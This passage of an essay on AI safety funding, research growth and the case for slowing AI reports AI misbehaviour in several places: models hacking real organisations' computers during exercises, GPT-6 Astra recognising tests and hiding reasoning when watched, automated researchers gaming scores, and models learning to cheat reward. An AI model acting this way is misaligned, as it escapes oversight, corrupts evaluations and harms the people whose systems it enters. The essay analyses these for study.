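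Safety research also has no widely accepted definition, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which had to create its own. An early count using its data put safety at 2 per cent of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The Observatory's *AI safety* credits American authors with 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference count found 2,328 papers over a slightly longer period. The Observatory searches far more than three conferences, but its much higher total probably also reflects a broader definition of safety.

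### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant of $160 million, for a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, is about ninety times what the whole field spent in 2014. Technical research alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

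The *AI safety funder bulletin* tries to cover all the main donors:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |
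| **Total** | **About $550 million** | **About $1.8 billion** |

Many of these figures are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Money that one funder passes to another is counted twice, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The table also omits governments and the companies' own safety teams. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and its American counterpart $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety groups in China have almost no money, but the Observatory found that Chinese safety articles grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent for American ones.

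Even so, spending on AI safety has grown enormously. The world spent about $1.75 million in 2014, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. In 2025, donors gave over 300 times what the field spent in 2014.

Safety research has probably grown less than its funding. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and some of its larger grants pay for higher salaries and more computing. The Singularity Institute had the same difficulty finding people in 2012, when it couldn't estimate what a Friendly AI team would cost.

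Investors put over $200 billion into AI companies in 2025, half of all technology funding (S&P Global, 2026). That is about $360 for each dollar that donors gave to safety. The comparison is rough because much of the $200 billion pays for products and sales, and some goes to safety. It can also be hard to classify a company's work as safety or capabilities. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence* (Singh, 2026) reports that the start-up Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

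Much of the money for safety research also comes from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Austin Chen suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If AI companies crashed, capabilities research would slow down, but safety research would also lose many of its donors.

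### Ten failures and an automated researcher

In 2011 Karnofsky expected that better AI would help with safety research. Coefficient Giving reports that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the field was short of money and people rather than useful ideas to try. The models were also starting to do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could help safety research keep up, now that they were helping to build their successors.

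The most ambitious test so far came in August 2026, from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from the model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce:

- agreeing with users who are wrong
- giving in to "jailbreaks", or harmful requests in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
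- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting the letter of a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and shared their results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

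Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 a method closed:

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

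The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark hidden from the automated researchers. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, the models behaved better in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations that might lead another to misbehave.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, it closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20 per cent. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the automated figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. The difference in cost may matter more, since an automated researcher cost about $4 an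 hour and a human $150.

Anthropic also says the methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities, which is too strong. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because it used too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The lower scores do make it unlikely that the models behaved better just because they had become more capable, which is the problem Ren and colleagues found with many safety benchmarks.

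Chen and colleagues confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running a finished method to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had been through little of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. MIRI's mathematicians had wanted an AI that could prove its more capable successor was safe. Sonnet 5 did not prove that the model was safe, but with only about 2,400 examples it made this slightly more capable model behave much better in tests.

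All this depends on having a good test. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher can't work on a failure nobody has thought to measure. Some failures may also appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety will improve more slowly than capabilities, where it is easier to see whether something worked.

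### What the developers couldn't see

In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during badly configured security exercises. Anthropic admitted in its review that its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

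OpenAI had a different problem with GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time when it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. She adds that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. Her account is second-hand and comes from an argument for slowing AI down. If her account is right, two of the main ways of checking a model, watching what it does in tests and reading its reasoning, became less reliable just as models became more dangerous.

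Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, now thinks such training can make the problem worse. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argued that models learn to pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thought none of the proposed remedies was reliable yet.

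Many speakers at a workshop of nearly 200 people in July 2026 were also worried about measurement. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions tests that give a model a fraction of the computing power it has in real use, and benchmarks where the models' knowledge exceeds that of the experts who mark their answers.

Capabilities researchers have outgrown some of their tests too, but only because their models passed them. The non-profit METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later cut recent figures by up to a fifth, but even with that cut the length grew about fiftyfold in two and a half years. Coefficient Giving noted that by March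 2026 METR was struggling to continue these measurements because the models could do so many of its tasks.

### Catching up or falling behind?

The optimistic reading is that safety research has grown from almost nothing into a field that works on real systems. MIRI had one full-time researcher at the end of 2013. Now hundreds of people can train a model to deceive users less often and measure the result. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models fairly well aligned.

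The pessimistic reading is that the gap between capabilities and safety research widened. AI funding grows each year by far more than the total spent on safety, models can work on their own for much longer, and developers are less sure what their best models will do. Hubinger's views also support this reading, since he remained very worried about future models.

Both describe the same figures, and the choice between them depends largely on whether *S* is fixed. If researchers need to find one theory of safety, it doesn't matter how much more other people spend on AI, as long as the theory is ready in time. In that case, going from a few researchers to several hundred is a huge gain. But if each new generation of models brings new failures, *S* grows as capabilities do. To use invented numbers, if researchers fix 100 problems a year while new models bring 150, after five years they are 250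 problems further behind, even if they are fixing ten times as many as they used to.

Falling failure rates on a fixed test are weak evidence either way, because a model may recognise the test. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing predictions of how often a model will misbehave in use and later comparing them with what happened. If their predictions got better as models became more capable, that would support the optimistic reading. Another useful test is to have one team secretly train a flaw into a model and see whether another team can find it, then repeat this with more capable models. Researchers could also check whether a fix survives when a company later trains the model for other tasks, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

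There is a little evidence of this kind. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, probably because of better training. But it couldn't identify a single root cause of the behaviour behind the incidents, and its checks failed to predict them. Safety research has clearly grown faster than it did in 2013, and by some counts faster than AI research as a whole. However, the 2026 evidence about the most capable models, which matter most for testing the strategy, favours the pessimistic reading.

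### Strategy or commercial need?

Companies would have done some of this work even without warnings about superintelligence, because a chatbot that invents facts, leaks private information or obeys instructions hidden in an email is a bad product. Steinhardt predicted in 2013 that companies would work on AI's values for this sort of reason. An AI that seeks power is less of a problem for today's customers, but it becomes a problem when a company lets the AI run its computers.

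The conference count gives some idea of how much safety research comes from the movement the early institutes started. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, or about 16 per cent. The true share is somewhat higher, because the search missed some links. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the movement. Some of those outsiders may have taken up the subject because people such as Bostrom and Tegmark had made it respectable, but the count can't show how many.

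The money and the training are easier to trace. Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, which began funding the field after its 2015 review, and Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student project to train safety researchers, which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and led more of the conference's safety papers than any other organisation in the count. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its former students work on AI safety and security. Coefficient has an obvious interest in telling this story, and its chief executive's wife works at MATS, but the project is a good example of Ord's 2014 argument that early recruiting would bring benefits later.

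Muehlhauser now works at Coefficient Giving. In 2012 he was looking for $462,000 to build an encyclopedia of AI risk. In 2026 he and a colleague recommended a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which studies how fast AI is advancing.

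## Why did some of its proponents later turn to slowing AI?

For years, most people who worried about advanced AI agreed that they shouldn't speed it up, but few considered trying to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why not. She had run the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so she was criticising her own community. Within four months of her essay, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had called for a pause in AI development and Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide moratorium.

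### Different standards of ambition

Grace told the history of the field as a joke in which some people try to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and give up after 15 years because it is too hard. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate so many people.

Her serious complaint was that people worked hard to overcome the huge difficulties of safety research, but treated the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. If Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about technical work, she wrote, he would have given up in 2005. She was less certain about what to do, but thought people's first guess should be that some attempt to slow AI was worth making, and that they should think hard before ruling out all such attempts.

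Many people had told her that the world always develops a valuable technology eventually. She answered with a list of technologies that people had held back. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have all avoided cloning humans without signing an agreement with one another, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there. Technologies can also be delayed without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

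These examples are good evidence against Yudkowsky's 2008 view that halting a technology usually requires everyone to cooperate, which is impossible. They are weaker evidence that people could slow AI, because human cloning did not attract the hundreds of billions of dollars being invested in AI. The strep vaccine example also shows that caution can lead to many deaths.

Another common objection was that regulators don't understand advanced AI and would write bad rules. Grace replied that bad rules still slow things down, because breaking a car takes much less knowledge than improving one. That is true if the aim is to slow everything, but a slowdown only helps safety researchers if it slows them less than everyone else. They now run many of their experiments on large models, so a clumsy rule could hold them back too. To avoid this, regulators would need some of the understanding Grace thought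 unnecessary.

She also disagreed with the view that a delay of a year or two was worthless. Each extra year adds eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Governments and public opinion can also change quickly, as they did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread, so a one-year delay may give people time to secure several more years.

### Is it really a race?

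The objection Grace examined most carefully was that if one country slows down, a less careful one will win. She used a simple game with two players. Building AI costs 1 unit. If only one player builds it, that player takes 10 units from the other. But AI might also destroy everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. The table gives a player's average result for three different chances of disaster:

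| | No risk | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only you build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no risk of disaster, building is better whatever the other player does. This is the arms race people usually have in mind. If disaster is certain, building is always worse. If the risk is 50 per cent, each player should do whatever the other does.

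With these payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90 per cent. Between the two, a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too. The payoffs are invented, and Grace points out that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the upper threshold stays at 90 per cent but the lower one falls to about 8 per cent. She reports that the median machine learning researcher surveyed gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, which is around the lower threshold.

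So countries aren't obviously in an arms race. At a wide range of risk levels, neither would gain by breaking an agreement the other kept, though they would still need a way to check compliance. The game also assumes that both players agree on the risk. If one government thinks the risk is 1 per cent, it will build AI, and then the other should too unless it thinks disaster is almost certain.

In a more complicated model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and capabilities. In one of her cases, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety and might do worse things with its victory. The best strategy in the model is still to put all effort into safety, because half of the benefit reaches the rival, who will then win with a safer AI. Grace called the models flawed and claimed only that the answer depends on many uncertain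 numbers. The result in this case depends on the rival using other people's safety work. Karnofsky had doubted in 2012 that a reckless team would do so.

### Friends in the laboratories

Four months before Grace's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander had pointed out that people who built AI and people who feared it were friendly and socialized as one community. In a post released in audio by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he compared this to oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community".

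In Grace's summary, Alexander also argued that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow American companies, and among those would mostly discourage the careful ones. It would also offend AI researchers whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that regulation would fail and that AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

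Grace thought it was odd to call this a betrayal. If AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, someone who asks them to be careful is on their side. Even if they did feel betrayed, that would be a reason for people in the AI safety community to keep quiet, but others could still campaign.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave three reasons for remaining opposed after reading the essay. He worried about an overhang, in algorithms as well as hardware. He expected restrictions to fall mainly on companies that admit they are building AGI and employ safety teams, and to miss companies that say they are only making powerful tools. He also thought his limited time was better spent on making AI safe.

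Shah's objections apply to some slowdowns much more than others. If governments banned large training runs for three years while the computing power companies own tripled every year (both numbers are invented), the first run after the ban could be 27 times as large as the last one before it. If governments limited chips as well, the overhang would be much smaller. A rule based on the amount of computing used would also cover companies regardless of what they called their products. Both remedies make a slowdown safer, but they also make it less likely because they require more of governments than a simple pause does.

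A reviewer writing more than a year later guessed that the essay had been very influential, since slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time it came out. He thought most of Grace's arguments were good but didn't like all of the results. The arguments that persuaded the public were about jobs, copyright, romance and disinformation, and he thought anyone who accepted those would have to oppose a large part of technology. He was tempted to ally himself with people who held such views, but worried that doing so would make it harder to think clearly.

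### MIRI changes course

Yudkowsky resisted the idea of slowing AI until quite late. In April 2022 he wrote that the danger wasn't primarily a social or political problem, because if the careful labs stopped, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. That June he argued that an agreement among the leading companies would only postpone the disaster unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

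In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was too little and didn't sign. In an article for *TIME* that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by governments.

MIRI then turned to slowing AI as well. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) summed up the change as growing pessimism about anyone solving alignment (getting an AI's goals right) in time, together with more hope for agreements between governments "to hit the brakes". In its strategy statement that January, MIRI ranked policy and public communication above research. It considered the new policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan that MIRI knew of.

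MIRI's leaders gave several reasons for their new hope. Yudkowsky's article was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and many readers who knew nothing about the subject reacted sensibly. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader asked everyone present for their probability of doom.

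The organisation had reversed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky realised this was wrong, and by about 2003 the Institute was working on how to make AI safe.

MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If they won't yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment they would later need to stop a dangerous project or the whole field. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the main audience for this message is policymakers.

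Yudkowsky and Soares now want to use the extra time to make people cleverer, for example by copying human minds into computers, rather than mainly for the kind of research MIRI used to do. They think humans at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all. The Institute's 2011 workshop had advised against speeding up work on copying minds because it might bring dangerous AI closer. A worldwide halt would largely remove that objection, but it would have to last until people developed a technology that may be many decades away, which is much more to ask for than a few extra years.

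One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the 2024 statement, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public relations, and that solid technical work aimed at regulators and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would not gain political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

By the end of 2025 the change was nearly complete. MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team and only "a small amount" of technical alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September, and it reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, more than four times what the whole field spent in 2014. It asked for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years and raised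 a little over $1.8 million, so either its old donors were less keen on the new work or it had asked for too much.

### Where the others ended up

Few of the others went as far as Yudkowsky, and some of them had never opposed slowing AI in the first place.

Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute changed their public request the most. Their 2015 open letter asked for more safety research, and their 2023 letter asked for a pause. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn were among the signers of the 2023 letter, but the leading companies didn't pause.

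**Luke Muehlhauser** moved towards regulation. In "12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy" (April 2023), he suggested tracking advanced chips, licensing the largest computing clusters and the most capable models, and finding a way to shut down dangerous training runs quickly. He still recommended funding alignment research. In 2011 he had endorsed slowing dangerous technologies without explaining how, so his 2023 proposals look more like a way to carry out that view than a change of mind.

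In 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe AI. In "We're Not Ready" (October 2023), he wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. But he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, and he favoured getting companies to agree in advance which dangerous abilities would require them to stop until they had better protection. He later joined Anthropic.

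Paul Christiano reached a similar position the same month. He thought that if people everywhere made preventing a catastrophe their top priority, a long, effectively enforced global pause, including limits on making some kinds of computing hardware, would reduce the risk significantly. They didn't, so he supported rules for companies as a more realistic step. A decade earlier he had opposed slowing the economy, but he had never said he opposed slowing AI.

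**Nick Bostrom** has moved the least towards restraint. In his recent paper on the timing of superintelligence, he warns about badly designed pauses and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He finds that, if only the people alive today count, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This is consistent with his point in 2014 that people who want to live long enough to benefit from AI have a reason to hurry.

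Dario Amodei never accepted the early strategy, so his later support for pacing AI was not a reversal. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who had told Musk in 2015 that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, agreed with Amodei about pacing.

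Pacing AI development is very different from halting it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes a post from that June in which Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up. MIRI welcomed this and told its supporters to ask politicians for a global halt, which Anthropic had not requested. A company that asks for an option to slow down can keep building at full speed until someone else creates that option.

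### What had changed since 2013?

Changes in AGI forecasts explain less of this turn than one might expect. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, around 2032. That was only three years earlier than the median date Yudkowsky gave in 2013. But the date was now so close that, in the earlier example of recruiting and delaying, a five-year delay would add more safety work than recruiting would.

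Disappointment with safety research mattered more to MIRI. Its own programmes had failed, and its leaders thought most of the research elsewhere avoided the hardest problems. Researchers who are pleased with recent progress have a different reason to want a slowdown, which is that a delay is more useful when more people can use it. An extra year in 2013 would have given MIRI one more researcher-year of mathematics, whereas the field now has about 600 technical safety researchers and would gain about 600 researcher-years.

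Public opinion has also changed, though unevenly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that research by the Seismic Foundation found the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Even so, FLI had persuaded public figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders to endorse a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI. Also in April, Sanders said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat.

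In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). MIRI has since mentioned calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. In 2010 almost nobody in the AI industry would have signed such a call. But viewing a post or signing a call takes little effort, and nobody yet knows how many of these people would support a slowdown that cost them money.

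The most important change for enforcement is that the best models now need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors can find the buildings that house these chips because they can use as much electricity as a city. Yudkowsky and colleagues had expected new software ideas, which are harder to monitor, to matter more than computers.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team propose a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications. It would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. In November 2025 the team also answered the objection that countries would cheat by running secret projects, and compared the proposed coalition to a defensive military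 alliance.

Better software would still weaken a limit on computing, though. If a limit caps training runs at a thousandth of the computing a dangerous one needs, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two thirds every year, the limit stops working after a little over six years. Governments would then have to keep lowering it, which would eventually affect ordinary businesses, or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect. Controlling chips therefore makes a slowdown of several years look feasible, but not a permanent halt.

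### Was the early choice a mistake?

A public campaign to slow AI in 2012 would almost certainly have failed, because so few AI researchers believed the warnings. Its failure might also have made the subject disreputable for years. By the time researchers signed the 2023 statements, a decade of books, conferences and technical papers had made the worry respectable, and the early groups deserve some of the credit.

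Waiting also gave people time to become dependent on AI, which made it harder to restrict. In an online discussion of fossil fuels, one commenter noted that governments had found it fairly easy to restrict genetically modified crops because the crops were new and hardly anyone depended on them. The whole economy runs on fossil fuels, so replacing them is slow and expensive. In 2013, AI was more like the crops, but it has since become more like fossil fuels. However, governments had no AI accidents to point to in 2013, and people seldom restrict something that has done no harm.

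Early AI-risk groups could have prepared for a slowdown instead of either campaigning for one or ignoring the subject. They could have studied how past treaties had worked, what inspectors would look for and which parts of the supply chain a government could control. This would have needed no publicity and offended no AI researchers. A few such studies would also have been cheap, since a paper on inspection needn't have cost more than the $20,000 Muehlhauser was offering in 2012 for one on decision theory.

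FLI invited research on monitoring hardware and software in 2015, but MIRI left the subject alone for much longer. In December 2025 its staff wrote that they were "only just beginning" to move from general questions about a halt to specifics, such as which laws would allow governments to monitor chips. Yudkowsky and colleagues had dismissed a treaty as hard to enforce fifteen years earlier, in 2010. They couldn't have designed chip inspections then, because nobody knew that chips would matter so much. But people looking for something to inspect might have noticed the importance of chips soon after 2012, when a neural network running on graphics processors won the ImageNet competition.

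Grace's criticism is therefore strongest where it faults the lack of thought given to slowing AI. Choosing research first was reasonable on the evidence of 2013, but it was unreasonable to treat the question as closed, especially for people who believed humanity's survival depended on the answer and whose list of reasons nobody had checked.

Defenders can fairly reply that the early groups were tiny, so time spent on treaties would have left less for mathematical research. But that research turned out to have limited importance, which weakens the defence.

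### Slowing down as differential progress

People who want to slow AI so that safety research can catch up still recommend differential progress. In the inequality *S*/*s* < *C*/*c*, they have turned from raising *s*, the speed of safety research, to lowering *c*, the speed of AI progress. Bostrom's 2002 definition already included both approaches.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has tried to estimate how much slowing AI could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He guessed that the risk was about 45 per cent if the world carried on much as it was, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he put it at about 7 per cent. Part of the difference comes from giving people time to apply existing safety research. He has since revised these guesses and now expects a smaller reduction.

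If people can get only a limited delay, they also have to decide when to use it. Slowing down late gives researchers time with the models they most need to study, but companies will resist harder by then, and nobody can be sure of recognising the right moment before it passes. Building an off switch early and using it late is meant to avoid this choice.

Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and three colleagues brought Bostrom's principle to a wider audience in "Differential Technology Development" (2022). They divided risk-reducing technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide the same benefits with less danger. For climate change, examples are capturing a coal plant's carbon, building sea walls and replacing the plant with solar panels.

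The substitutes are the most interesting addition for AI. A company that wants new medicines could use a narrow program that predicts protein folding instead of a general agent, and would then have less to lose from a slowdown in AGI. Grace makes a similar suggestion for people who hope AI will help them live longer. The three categories don't solve the classification problem that troubled Nielsen, since people can still disagree about whether a technology is defensive or offensive. But Sandbrink and his colleagues thought governments can sometimes predict this well enough to act, as they have with clean energy.

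In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in his essay "My Techno-Optimism". The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and differential development. He wanted to speed up technologies such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking what is true. His approach appeals to people who like technology and distrust governments, because nobody has to stop developing technology. That is also its weakness, since an air filter can help against an engineered virus but not against a superintelligence that can find another way to attack.

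Buterin seems to have recognised this. In January 2025 he suggested that, if stronger measures became necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would work only with weekly approval from several international bodies. His programme, like Bostrom's original one, now includes a way of slowing development, although he would keep it in reserve.

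Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked out in 2015 how to divide effort between early and late AGI, applied the idea within AI itself. In "AI Tools for Existential Security" (2025), he and Lizka Vaintrob argued that people could speed up particular uses of AI that help society cope with the rest of AI. They suggested tools for forecasting and judging evidence, tools that help rivals negotiate and check that agreements are kept, and AI that does safety research. People can develop such tools sooner by collecting the right training data or building a good product, without making the underlying model more capable.

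Some of these tools would make a slowdown easier. Governments that could easily verify each other's promises would have less reason to race, and in Grace's game that can be enough to change the best choice from building to holding back. The tools have the same weakness as earlier safety research, because an AI that is good at negotiating can also manipulate people, and a profitable forecasting tool gives investors another reason to fund the next model.
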